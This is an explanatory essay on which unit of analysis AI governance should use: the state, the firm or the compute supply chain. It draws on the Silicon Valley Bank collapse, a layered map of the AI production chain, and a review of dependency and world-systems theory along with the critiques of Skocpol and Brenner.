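# The State, the Firm or the Compute Supply Chain: Which Unit AI Governance Should Analyse, and What World-Systems Theory Implies

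## What is a unit of analysis, and why does AI governance have to choose one?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, treaties and company policies that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Researchers who study it and officials who write its rules have to choose what to examine. Some compare countries, asking which has the most data centres or the strictest law. Others examine the companies that build the most capable systems, or the suppliers whose machines, factories and data centres turn silicon into computing power. Social scientists call the thing a study sets out to explain its unit of analysis.

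The American Political Science Association (APSA), in *The Unit of Analysis*, describes the unit of analysis as the "who" or "what" of a study. If the question is whether countries with a coastline trade more than landlocked ones, the unit is the country. The researcher may collect data on something else, which DeCarlo (2018), in *Unit of analysis and unit of observation*, calls the unit of observation. A study of how colleges deal with students' addiction to gadgets, for example, has colleges as its unit of analysis but might use written policies as its data. Confusing the levels leads to two well-known errors. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. For example, a country could have many AI chips even though none of its own companies can afford to rent them. Reductionism is drawing conclusions about the whole from data on individuals.

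Policy arguments need two more notions. The first is the party held responsible, meaning whoever has to answer for an outcome. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible", which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The difference between causing a harm and being liable for it matters most here. A storm can sink a ship but can't be sued, and an employer may owe damages for a crash that its driver caused. The second notion is the point of intervention, the place where someone applies a rule or a remedy, which may not be where the problem started.

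### How the four came apart in a bank failure

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. *The Fed's Monetary Tightening and the Risk Levels of US Banks* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2023) summarises how four economists studied the episode. They collected the regulatory filings of all 4,844 US banks with federal deposit insurance, so their unit of observation was the individual bank.

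Much of their explanation lies above that level. In the year before the collapse, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate by nearly 4.5 percentage points, which cut the market value of the banks' long-term assets by $2.2 trillion, close to the book equity of the entire banking system. A bank can survive such losses as long as its depositors don't withdraw their money. But depositors with balances above the insurance limit could lose money if the bank fails, so each has a reason to withdraw if they suspect the others will. The economists estimated that if half of the uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money, 186 banks would have faced a self-fulfilling run.

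Which unit explains the failure depends on the question. Someone who asks why this bank fell and its neighbour did not will look at the bank, including how much it relied on uninsured deposits. Explaining why so many banks were fragile in the same spring requires looking at the system.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the board and managers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), its own supervisors for being slow, and a loosening of its rules. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, triple the average of its peers. The court cases focused on the managers. In October 2025, a federal judge ruled that former executives and directors must face a negligence suit from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). A separate trial concerned $1.71 billion that the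 bank's parent company had kept on deposit there. In closing arguments, the FDIC pointed to mismanagement and the other side to an "unprecedented" bank run (Law360, *FDIC Says Excessive Risk Dooms SVB's $1.7B Claim*). The FDIC kept the money after a judge found on 28 August 2026 that management had negligently put yield ahead of safety (Williams, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*, 2026). Both sides could have been right about the causes, because a run can be a system-wide event and still do its worst damage where managers have left a bank exposed.

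The rescue went mostly to other people. *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) announced a guarantee for every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, along with Federal Reserve funding for other banks. The senior managers lost their jobs, but firing them could not have calmed depositors elsewhere. Banks, including ones that had done nothing wrong, were to cover through a levy any loss to the insurance fund from protecting uninsured depositors.

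Bank supervisors were arguing about their unit of analysis long before AI governance faced the question. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, contrasted supervision aimed at keeping each institution sound with supervision aimed at protecting the whole system. A single bank that tightens its lending in a recession is being prudent, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and their existing loans get worse. Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suspected that supervisors leaned towards the single institution partly because of a "tendency to map tools, which necessarily operate on individual institutions, into goals". It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by assuming that, because a rule has to act on something an inspector can find, that thing is also the source of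 the problem.

### The AI production chain

Making and running an AI service takes many steps, usually in several countries. The list below gives them in rough order from raw material to user, with one typical company for each. The market shares come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's attempt to measure concentration at each layer on one scale.

1. Minerals: chips, power grids and batteries need refined metals. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining, and the state-owned aluminium company Chalco is one of its producers.
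2. Chipmaking machines: ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits onto silicon.
3. Fabrication: TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips and does about 90% of the advanced packaging that binds processor and memory into a working AI chip. (A common figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication, 92%, goes back to a 2021 source.)
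4. Chip design: Nvidia, in the United States, draws up the chips but leaves the manufacturing to TSMC. It then sells the finished product, which is why design sits after fabrication here even though the drawing comes first.
5. Data centres and cloud: Microsoft, also American, installs chips in very large numbers and rents out the computing power. The buildings can stand wherever there is land and electricity; Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia.
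6. Data work: people write examples, label images and text, and check a model's answers. Scale AI, an American company, organises such work, and its workers have included people in Kenya and the Philippines.
7. Model development: OpenAI, in the United States, uses the computing power and the data to train a general-purpose model.
8. Deployment: another business puts the model in front of users, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did in 2024 with a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

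"Compute" is short for computing power, and the compute supply chain runs from chipmaking machines to cloud services. The AI production chain is longer and also includes minerals, energy, data work, models and deployment. Some scholars prefer the term "value chain". *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) uses "supply chain" only for the flow of material inputs, and "value chain" when also considering who adds value at each step and whom the process affects. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes tracking technical resources from studying the division of labour.

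The choice of chain determines what an analysis covers. Akimitsu lists data among the ingredients of a trained model but does not measure a layer for the people who label it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports a similar gap in rule-making, with labour and environmental protections "at the edges" of AI governance even though the industry relies on data workers, energy, water and land.

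The numbered order also makes the industry look tidier than it is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which one company can be both supplier and customer to another, and in which investment can run in a circle, from one company to a second, then to a third and back to the first. The project illustrates DeCarlo's distinction. Its unit of analysis is the organisation, and it has linked about 9,700 actors. Its unit of observation is the public document, and it gathered more than 13,000 of these, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The map therefore omits any private deal that never reached such a document. Coverage is also densest around the 36 model providers where the search began.

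### One service, seen by three regulators

No company is known to run exactly the service described here, but each part of it has real counterparts. A chatbot answers health questions for people in Brazil. It runs on chips that Nvidia designed in the United States and TSMC made in Taiwan on Dutch machines. An operator in Johor, in southern Malaysia, installed the chips and rents them to the American company that developed the model and runs it there. Before launch, contract workers in Kenya checked thousands of the model's answers. After the launch, the chatbot gives a user in São Paulo the wrong dosage for a medicine.

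What a national regulator sees depends on the country. Brazil's health authorities can see the patient and the app. Kenya's labour ministry could inspect the workers' pay and contracts. Malaysia's officials can see the data centre, and they keep count of such buildings. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports 117 data centres with a maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes protests over a data centre complex in Johor, the first of their kind in the country, amid worry about resources. An official could not learn from these figures or complaints which model runs in a data centre, let alone what it told someone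 in Brazil.

A company regulator would begin with the developer. It could ask for the company's spending, safety tests, incident records and contracts, and with enough legal authority it could do so across borders. The wrong dose might well appear in those records. The Kenyan workers would probably appear as a payment to a contractor, and the power and water that Johor supplies would probably be included in the price of rented computing.

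A chip regulator would want to know how many chips of each type are in the building, who owns them and who can use them remotely. The United States already asks such questions. Mustaffa reports that in November 2026 it blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. It said there was a "significant risk" that those three would divert advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users or uses. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host or serve any of the seven. If the developer in the composite were Chinese, nothing would change for the patient in São Paulo, but nearly everything would change for the chip regulator, because Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from getting access to advanced chips through Southeast Asian data centres.

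The American rules may also affect the figures that Malaysian officials collect. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one unnamed source's guess, but if investment did fall, an analyst with data on Malaysia alone would have trouble explaining why.

### Why the choice matters, and the three candidates

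Two people can count the same things, group them differently and reach opposite conclusions. Akimitsu's measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each participant's share of a market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal competitors score 1,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's sample for 2025 holds 164 frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time. Grouped by developer, they score around 490, about what twenty equal companies would produce. Chinese organisations released 79 of the models and American ones 68, however, and squaring those two shares alone gives a score above 4,000 when the grouping is by country. Is the making of frontier models concentrated? There is no answer until somebody picks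 a unit. (The index counts releases here, so it is silent on how good or how widely used each model was.)

Most work on AI governance takes the state, the firm or the compute supply chain as its unit of analysis. The state is the familiar choice, used in national strategies, country rankings and talk of an AI race between the United States and China. Cen and colleagues choose the firm, as do lawmakers who favour entity-based regulation, in which rules are triggered by features of a company, such as its spending, instead of features of a single model. The compute supply chain is the newest candidate. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argued that governments can detect large collections of chips, count them and withhold them, and that very few companies can supply them. They called compute a "key intervention point", which is a claim about where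 rules can take effect and leaves open whether the supply chain also explains who gains and who loses from AI.

Dependency theorists and world-systems analysts, who belong to two related schools in the study of development, object to using the state as the unit of explanation. They argue that countries are parts of a single world economy with one division of labour, so a study of Malaysia or Kenya on its own leaves out the ties to richer countries that shape how either can develop.

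## Why did dependency and world-systems theorists reject the country as the unit?

For about twenty years after the Second World War, most Western social scientists who studied poor countries worked within modernisation theory. They thought every society moved from tradition to modernity, mainly through changes inside its own borders. Moran (2009), in *Studying Long-Term Large-Scale Change*, identifies three assumptions in the theory: the change happens within the nation-state, there is only one transition, and countries become more alike as they make it.

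The economist Walt Rostow gave the best-known version in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). Each country starts as a traditional society, builds up the preconditions for growth, "takes off", drives to maturity and arrives at high mass consumption. Rostow subtitled the book *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, and Chian (2025), in *Wallerstein after ’68*, treats it as a product of the Cold War. But official Soviet Marxism had a ladder too, from feudalism through capitalism to socialism, and its authors also expected each country to climb alone. The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein attacked both under one name, "developmentalism", as Goldfrank (2000) recounts in *Paradigm Regained?*

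If either ladder is real, the country is the right unit. A researcher can treat Britain, Brazil and Ghana as separate runs of the same experiment and ask whether Ghana still lacks savings, schools or entrepreneurs. This approach assumes that society, economy and state share the same borders, which makes the country the natural unit of study. Critics call this assumption methodological nationalism. Moran complains that many researchers chose countries out of academic custom and because the statistics came by country, not for any theoretical reason. They also tended to generalise from a dozen or so rich nations, although even the richest 22 had less than 13% of the world's people.

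### Dependency theory

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America, raised an early objection around 1950, and it concerned trade. He divided the world economy into an industrial centre and a periphery that sold it food and raw materials, and he argued that the terms of trade worked against the periphery. A country's terms of trade are the price of what it sells relative to the price of what it buys:

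$$\text{terms of trade} = \frac{\text{price index of exports}}{\text{price index of imports}}$$

Suppose 100 sacks of coffee buy one tractor. If the ratio falls by a third, the same tractor costs 150 sacks.

Prebisch's explanation was based on who keeps the gains when production improves. In the centre, unions and companies with few competitors turn higher productivity into higher wages and profits, so prices fall little. In the periphery, many growers compete and there are always more people looking for work, so the gains go to buyers as lower prices. If Brazil got better at growing coffee, most of the benefit could therefore go to coffee drinkers abroad. An economist who studied Brazil alone would see improving farms and stagnant incomes, and might well blame Brazilian institutions.

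Latin America exported more than it imported in every year from 1946 to 1968. Even so, Dos Santos (1970), in *The Structure of Dependence*, estimates that worsening terms of trade cost the region (without Cuba) about $26.4 billion between 1951 and 1966, or $15.9 billion if Venezuela is also excluded. The calculation uses 1950 prices as its base, which probably makes the loss look bigger, because the Korean War was pushing up raw material prices around then.

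Dos Santos, a Brazilian economist, also gave a definition that later writers often quote. He called a country dependent when its economy is "conditioned by the development and expansion of another economy" that dominates it. Dominant countries can expand under their own power, while dependent ones expand only as a reflection of that expansion, which can help or harm them. So a dependent country isn't necessarily getting poorer, but it lacks control over whether it grows.

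He distinguished three historical forms:

- Colonial dependence rested on trade monopolies, together with control of land, mines and forced labour.
- Financial-industrial dependence took hold in the late nineteenth century, when foreign investors paid for mines and plantations that supplied the centre.
- Technological-industrial dependence came after 1945, when multinational companies began to build factories in poor countries to sell to people there.

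Dos Santos thought that industrialising left a country dependent on its old export sector and on foreign companies. Its factories need machines that it can't make, and foreign companies hold the patents. Buying the machines takes foreign currency, which the export sector earns, so the government has to protect that sector and the political power of the landowners who run it. If foreign currency is short, the government also has to let the patent holders bring the machines in as their own investment.

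His most striking figures are on profits. From 1946 to 1967, US companies brought $5.4 billion of new capital into Latin America for direct investment and sent $14.8 billion of profits home, about $2.70 out for every dollar in. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because profits come from the whole stock of past investment, while new capital is only the latest addition to it. A successful long-term investment will usually end up with more money leaving than arriving. His case is better supported by funding figures, which show that foreign ownership was growing largely on local earnings. Between 1957 and 1964, only 11.8% of the funds for US direct investment in the region came from the United States, and about three quarters came from the companies' own income and depreciation allowances in Latin America.

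### Frank and Cardoso on whether a dependent country can develop

The German-American economist Andre Gunder Frank made the most sweeping case against studying countries one by one. Antunes de Oliveira, in *A Radical Invitation for Latin America*, describes Frank's 1966 essay, *The Development of Underdevelopment*, as widely recognised as a founding text of dependency theory. Frank argued that the rich countries may once have been *undeveloped* but were never *underdeveloped*, because underdevelopment is what the expansion of capitalism produced in the places it subordinated. Poor countries were therefore not at an early stage of development, since the process that made Europe rich had also made them underdeveloped.

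Frank applied the same reasoning inside countries. He argued that the world market had reached the backward regions of Latin America long ago and had made them backward. Many economists thought instead that these societies were "dual", with a modern half connected to the world market and a backward half that it had not yet reached. In Brazil, the Northeast, the gold-mining interior of Minas Gerais and the North each prospered as an exporter, then fell into poverty when demand or productivity dropped and investors lost interest. Frank called the dominant places metropoles and the subordinate ones satellites. A national capital could be both a satellite of Europe or the United States and a metropole to its own provinces.

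São Paulo was a hard case for Frank because it had built the largest industrial base in Latin America. He argued that its industry had drained the rest of Brazil and was itself falling under foreign control, so its development would stay limited. He concluded that poor countries could now develop only by getting free of most of these ties.

The sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who later became president of Brazil, looked at the same factories and, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (a 1972 article), dismissed the "development of underdevelopment" as an unhelpful play on words. Foreign companies had changed what they invested in. Manufacturing's share of US direct investment in Latin America rose from 7% in 1929 to 34% in 1968. In Brazil the share rose from 24% to 69%, and in Mexico from 1% to 68%. A company that mines copper for export doesn't need local customers, but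 Volkswagen wanted to sell cars to Brazilians, so it needed at least some of them to prosper. Development and dependence could therefore go together. Brazil remained dependent because the machines and technology still came from the centre.

Cardoso described the split in *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States* (1977). He wrote that Frank, the Brazilian economist Ruy Mauro Marini and, to a certain extent, Dos Santos thought dependent capitalism relied on squeezing workers, could not build a home market and tended to stagnate. Cardoso and others thought that in some countries, though not across the whole periphery, foreign capital sped up industry and produced both wealth and misery, much as capitalism had in Europe.

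Cardoso was right about growth. Brazil's economy grew by around 10% a year between 1968 and 1973, which is hard to call stagnation. Frank could still say that he had predicted "limited" development, not zero growth, and both agreed that control of technology stayed abroad. But Frank had implied that breaking completely with the world market was the only way forward, and the Brazilian boom counts against that.

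They also disagreed about where to look for causes. Cardoso and Faletto (1979), in *Dependency and development in Latin America*, a book first published in Spanish ten years earlier, argued that outside pressure works through classes and alliances inside the country. In some Latin American countries local families kept hold of the export business, and in others foreign companies owned it outright. The same world market therefore met different local elites with different interests, and each country's politics took a different course. Cardoso and Faletto also kept apart three things that Frank tended to merge:

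- *Underdevelopment* refers to how little an economy has diversified.
- *Periphery* refers to the job it does in the world market.
- *Dependence* refers to the conditions under which its economy and politics can work, given its links to world production, and so to who controls its decisions.

Argentina and Brazil, for instance, began making capital goods such as machinery while foreigners controlled their industry. China and Cuba gained some control over their own decisions without becoming rich.

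Marini (2021) took a position between the two. In his 1973 essay *Dialectics of Dependency*, he called Frank's formula "impeccable" but faulted him for treating a colony and a dependent country as the same thing. For Marini, dependence is a relationship between formally independent nations.

Not every dependency theorist rejected the country as the unit. Cardoso kept it as the place where outside forces and local politics meet, and he complained that American readers had reduced dependency to outside forces alone. *Question of Dependency* supports his complaint, reporting that people usually understood dependency as a relation between countries and not between classes. Cardoso also opposed turning dependency into a set of hypotheses with a score for each country, because he thought this would reduce a process of struggle to static variables. His objection has some merit, but it also made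 his view hard to test.

### Wallerstein's argument for the world-system

Wallerstein began as a specialist on Africa. According to Goldfrank, he studied in Paris under Georges Balandier, who taught that the right unit for studying change under colonial rule was the colony, not the tribe. The same reasoning suggests that if scholars can't explain a village without the colony that taxes it and recruits its workers, they can't explain the colony without the empire and the markets it supplies. In the 1960s Wallerstein and his colleague Terence Hopkins were still looking for a better way to compare national societies. By 1974, when Wallerstein published the first volume of *The Modern World-System*, he had decided that national societies were the wrong unit to start from.

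His argument of that year goes roughly like this:

1. People belong to the same social system when they depend on one another's work for what they need. A real social system is therefore largely self-contained, and most of what changes it comes from inside.
2. The edge of the system is the edge of its division of labour. It may or may not match the border of a state.
3. A division of labour that crossed political borders took shape in Europe in the sixteenth century. By the nineteenth it covered the globe.
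4. Today's states are therefore parts of one system, and none of them is a social system in its own right.
5. What a part is like depends partly on its place in the whole.
6. Anyone who wants to explain change in a country should therefore begin with the system and the country's place in it.

The first two steps are definitions, which may or may not be useful, and the third is a claim about history. The argument depends mostly on the word "partly" in step 5. Knowing that a country belongs to a larger system does not tell us how much the system explains. The sociologist Theda Skocpol and the historian Robert Brenner attacked the argument near this point, saying that Wallerstein gave too much weight to trade and too little to domestic class relations.

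In his closing chapter, *Theoretical Reprise*, Wallerstein (1974) counted very few real social systems in history. The smallest, which he called mini-systems, were subsistence economies that paid no regular tribute to outsiders. The rest were world-systems, which were either world-empires, such as Rome, where one political authority rules the whole division of labour, or world-economies, which have many political authorities and no overall ruler. *Sociocultural Systems* explains that in both kinds of world-system, those at the centre draw a surplus from outlying areas.

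"World" here means a self-contained world, which need not cover the whole planet. Wallerstein writes in *Sociological Theory* that how far a world-economy can extend depends on transport and communications. He adds that its division of labour is geographical as well as occupational, with different tasks concentrated in different places.

States still matter a great deal in this account. Wallerstein (1974), in *Dependence in an Interdependent World*, argued that capitalism needs a market bigger than any state. Because there are many governments and no world government, nobody can legislate against the system as a whole, and sellers can ask their own governments for tariffs, subsidies or monopolies whenever open competition doesn't suit them. He concluded that a socialist state that owned all its factories but sold on the world market was in effect one big capitalist firm. In Martin's view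 (2000, *Still Partners and Still Dissident After All These Years?*), this combination of a worldwide economy and divided political rule set world-systems theorists apart from dependency theorists. Wallerstein and Hopkins also stressed that core and periphery shape each other, and they thought it futile for a single country to leave the system. The Egyptian economist Samir Amin later argued for "delinking" from it.

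### Core, periphery and unequal exchange

In world-systems analysis, "core" and "peripheral" strictly describe kinds of production, though analysts routinely apply the words to countries. A core process is one that few producers can carry out, perhaps because of patents, know-how or state protection, so profits and wages tend to be high. Many producers compete in a peripheral process, so profits and wages are low. A core country is one where core processes cluster, but most countries have some of both kinds.

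No product is inherently a core product. Wallerstein gives the example of sixteenth-century Poland, a peripheral country that sold wheat to Holland in exchange for textiles. Four centuries later, many peripheral countries were making textiles, while core countries exported wheat. Analysts therefore have to classify production by its wages and profit margins at the time, rather than by a list of "advanced" industries.

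Wallerstein used the economist Arghiri Emmanuel's idea of unequal exchange to explain how trade between the two could leave one side worse off even if both agree to it. In a simple example, two different products each need ten hours of work, labour is the only cost, and sellers in both places add 25% for profit.

| | Core product | Peripheral product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of work | 10 | 10 |
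| Hourly wage | $20 | $4 |
| Wage cost | $200 | $40 |
| Profit at 25% | $50 | $10 |
| Price | $250 | $50 |

One core product costs as much as five peripheral ones, so ten hours of work in the core trade for fifty in the periphery. The trade balances perfectly in dollars, at $250 each way, which is why nothing odd would show up in the trade statistics. With equal profit rates, the ratio of hours is simply the ratio of wages:

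$$\frac{\text{peripheral hours given}}{\text{core hours received}} = \frac{\text{core wage}}{\text{peripheral wage}} = \frac{20}{4} = 5$$

An obvious reply is that workers in rich countries earn more because they produce more. Emmanuel and Wallerstein tried to set this aside by assuming equal productivity, and their argument depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the peripheral product takes twenty hours to make with older equipment but would take ten with the core's methods. Its price rises to $100, and one core product now buys two and a half of them. Ten hours of core labour still exchange for fifty hours of peripheral labour. But with the core's methods, those two and a half products would have taken only 25 hours, so 25 of the 40 extra hours come from slow methods and 15 from low pay. Counting hours alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

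It also leaves open why wages differ. Emmanuel thought wages depended largely on what a society had come to regard as a decent living, and that prices followed from wages. Capital crosses borders and evens out profit rates, but most workers cannot move to where wages are higher. Wallerstein added that workers in core countries had organised and used their states to push pay up. Many mainstream economists would say instead that high wages result from high productivity. Unequal exchange is a theory of exploitation only if Emmanuel is at least partly right that wages determine prices.

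### The semi-periphery

Wallerstein thought that two positions, core and periphery, were not enough. Semi-peripheral countries fall between the two in their wages, profit margins and exports. They sell one kind of product to the core and another to the periphery. They also have the strongest reason to involve the state. They can't rely on the open market for higher profits, so their governments often try to reserve the home market for domestic producers.

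He gave a political and an economic reason why the system needs a middle. Politically, revolt would be likely if a small rich group faced a large and uniformly poor one, whereas people in between tend to notice that they are better off than those below. Economically, owners need somewhere cheaper to move their capital when wages in leading industries rise and their equipment ages. Both reasons are plausible accounts of what middling countries do for everyone else, but they do not explain how a particular country became one, since a system's need for something does not create it.

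Wallerstein concluded from this that states cannot all "develop" at the same time, because those that rise do so at the expense of others that decline. This is close to true by definition if "develop" means joining the core, because a process that everyone can carry out is no longer a core process. But it doesn't follow that people in all states can't eat better and live longer at the same time. Wallerstein himself accepted that even the less rewarded can gain in absolute terms while the world economy is expanding.

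### Commodity chains

A division of labour that spans the world is hard to observe. In 1977, Hopkins and Wallerstein proposed studying it through what they called commodity chains. The researcher picks a consumer product and works backwards through everything that went into it. For a shirt, that includes the sewing, the cloth, the yarn, the cotton, the transport between steps and even the food the cotton pickers ate. At each step the researcher asks where the work happened, how its organisers recruited and paid the workers, and how much profit stayed there.

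National trade figures show that cotton left one country and shirts entered another, but not that the pickers were enslaved or that one merchant house controlled four of the steps. In 1986 Hopkins and Wallerstein reported on the chains for ships and wheat flour before 1800. They wanted to know whether production had crossed borders that early, as step 3 of Wallerstein's argument requires. Later research on value chains grew out of this idea, though much of it set aside the system as a whole and studied single industries.

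### How the research question changes

Research on inequality shows how the choice of unit changes the question. As Moran puts it, a researcher who compares countries asks why incomes are more unequal in Latin America than in Western Europe. That researcher then looks for causes inside each country, perhaps in taxes, schools or land ownership. A world-systems analyst asks how each region came to have its level of inequality, and whether the two levels are related.

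The second question matters because a comparison needs cases that are independent of one another. If Sweden's equality is connected to Brazil's inequality, the two countries are not separate pieces of evidence about what makes a society equal.

Moran, in work with the sociologist Roberto Patricio Korzeniewicz, argues that inequality within countries and inequality between them are related. Rich countries set up institutions that protected their own people from competition, which kept inequality at home fairly low. Those institutions also pushed the competition onto people elsewhere and shut most of them out of the better opportunities. Someone who studies only rich countries will see societies that increasingly reward education and effort, and may be right about those countries. Across the world as a whole, though, a person's country of birth affects their position more than anything they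 achieve within it. Moran therefore counts nationality, like race in Brazil or South Africa, as a status assigned at birth that sorts people into rich and poor.

He argues that the privileges of wealthy nations' populations depended on keeping others out. Unlike Frank, he denies that these populations gained their privileges by making much of the rest of the world poor. To support his argument about exclusion, he would need evidence about borders and market access as well as colonial plunder. He compares the change of view to one within the United States. In the 1950s, most American social scientists who studied equality looked at male workers and their employers. After the 1960s, they had to rethink the subject to include relations between men and women.

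## How well does the case against comparing countries hold up?

In 1977, three years after Wallerstein made the world-system his unit of analysis, Skocpol and Brenner each published a long critique that scholars who dismiss the approach still cite. *Alive and Well*, a defence of world-systems analysis by people who practise it, counts Skocpol and Brenner among the critics who never really understood the approach. But the Italian sociologist Giovanni Arrighi, who worked in the same tradition, thought his colleagues had rejected valid objections for fear that accepting them would look like weakness (*Capitalism and the Modern World-System*, 1997).

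### Strong states in the wrong places

Wallerstein argued that core countries have strong states, which protect their producers' profits, and that peripheral countries have weak ones. Skocpol objected that the Dutch Republic was the leading core country in the seventeenth century, yet its state was weak by most standards. In *The origins of capitalist development*, Brenner added that France had an unusually strong state but did not belong to the core. Prussia's state was also unusually strong, yet its lords kept their peasants in serfdom much as Polish lords did. Brenner also noted that Wallerstein credited strong states for Russia's and Japan's escape from the periphery. If that is right, the state determined the country's position rather than the other way round.

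Wallerstein answered with a different measure of strength, which Chian breaks into five parts: how far a state helps its producers compete abroad, its military power, its ability to raise money without reducing profits, how quickly its officials decide, and whether its property owners can form a stable alliance. The Dutch do better on this list than on the size of their bureaucracy. But the list mostly measures what a state does for its producers in world markets, and a core country is by definition one whose producers do well there. Arrighi called the link between core position and state strength "largely tautological". He also thought that Skocpol's measures, such as standing armies, left out the power that comes from controlling markets and world money. A proper test would need a measure of state strength that doesn't require first knowing how rich the country's merchants were.

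Skocpol also found it curious that a theory meant to play down the nation-state should give states such a decisive role. Arrighi thinks she misread Wallerstein, who stopped using the state as a unit of analysis but kept it in his theory as an institution. Similarly, someone who studies a football league instead of a single club can still say that clubs matter a great deal.

Skocpol's other main objection was that Wallerstein explains the parts by the needs of the whole. Feudal Europe went through a long crisis between about 1300 and 1450. In her reading, Wallerstein wrote as if the crisis "had to be solved" for Europe to survive, and presented the capitalist world-economy as the solution. A full explanation would also have to show who did what, and why it was in their interest. Wallerstein tried to provide this by suggesting that desperate landlords turned themselves into capitalists. Arrighi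 says this made as little sense to him as it did to Brenner and Skocpol.

Skocpol proposed a better mechanism, military competition between European states. Arrighi accepts it and thinks the historian William McNeill later supported her by tracing much of Europe's industrial and commercial advance to arms races. This is a problem for Wallerstein's history but much less of one for his choice of unit, since an arms race is a relationship between states and nobody can observe one by studying France alone.

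### Class relations in Poland and England

Brenner's critique goes deeper, because it concerns what makes an economy grow at all. Wallerstein defined capitalism as production for sale at the greatest possible profit, and assumed that people who produce for profit will keep finding better methods. Brenner replied that plenty of societies have produced for the market without any such habit. Whether the market forces people to innovate depends on how they get their living, and he contrasted three situations:

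- A serf-lord who sees the price of grain rise can demand more days of labour. His serfs feed themselves from their own plots and have little reason to take care of his tools, so better equipment gains him little. He may do better to spend the money on armed men.
- A peasant who owns land grows a bit of everything to be sure of eating, and sells what is left. Specialising would be risky.
- A tenant farmer in England paid a market rent and hired workers who had no land. If a neighbour produced more cheaply, the tenant had to catch up or lose the farm.

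Only the tenant is under constant pressure to raise output per worker. Brenner argues that this pressure came from the outcome of struggles between lords and peasants, which went differently in England, France and Eastern Europe, and that trade alone could not have produced it.

Brenner used grain to test Wallerstein's view that Poland was peripheral partly because it supplied raw materials, which supposedly take less skill and capital than manufactures. English farmers also grew grain, with far more of both, so the product can't be what made Poland poor. Brenner also disputed the direction in which wealth flowed. Emmanuel's theory of unequal exchange requires capital that can move to wherever profits are highest, but serfdom tied up the land and labour that such capital would have needed. When Western demand for Eastern grain grew in the seventeenth century, prices rose more than output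 did. The terms of trade moved in Poland's favour, so if anything the core was transferring wealth to the periphery. This seriously weakens unequal exchange as an account of early modern Europe, but it has little bearing on trade today, when investors can build a factory almost anywhere.

Brenner also did not think that plunder could explain growth, because someone still has to invest the wealth productively. The economic historian Patrick O'Brien estimated that trade with the periphery came to at most about 4% of European output even in the late 1700s, and he pointed out that Spain and Portugal stagnated despite their huge empires. The American sociologist Julian Go, who reports these points in *Occluding the Global* (2014), replies that a small sum can matter a lot if it pays for a critical sector. That is possible, but someone would have to show which sector and how much.

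Wallerstein dismissed Brenner's position as "England-centered Marxism", which does little to answer it. Arrighi's reply is better. He grants that Brenner explains part of why England became the centre of capitalist production, but says Brenner explains even less than Wallerstein does about how the world market that made this possible came about. He also concedes that a country's class relations can't be reduced to its place in the core or periphery, but adds that its place can't be reduced to its class relations either.

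The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose two fields get the same rain, and the one with clay soil yields two tonnes while the one with loam yields five. The soil explains the three-tonne difference, but comparing the fields doesn't show what either would yield in a drought. Brenner compared regions that the same world market had reached, so his evidence shows that class relations affected which regions grew economically, but not that the market mattered little.

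### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1960 South Korea was poorer per person than the Philippines. In 1997 the International Monetary Fund began to list both South Korea and Taiwan among the advanced economies, and Taiwan now makes the world's most advanced chips. As they grew richer, both exported as much as they could, mainly to rich countries. This is hard to reconcile with Frank's view that a poor country could develop only by freeing itself from most of its ties to rich ones.

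Wallerstein's theory more easily accommodates newly industrial countries such as South Korea and Taiwan. His 1974 essay on dependence described three ways a country might move up, which were seizing a chance when the world economy contracts, being promoted by invitation from the core, and relying on itself. South Korea and Taiwan look like cases of invitation. Both were front-line Cold War allies of the United States, which gave them aid and opened its market to their goods. McMichael (2000), in *World-Systems Analysis, Globalization, and Incorporated Comparison*, observes that the broader unit of analysis allowed the theory to accommodate these countries while the gap between the global north and south persisted. Wallerstein published the idea before most of their rise, so he did not invent it to rescue the theory. But he did not predict which countries would rise, and almost any country's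 rise can be explained afterwards by one of the three routes.

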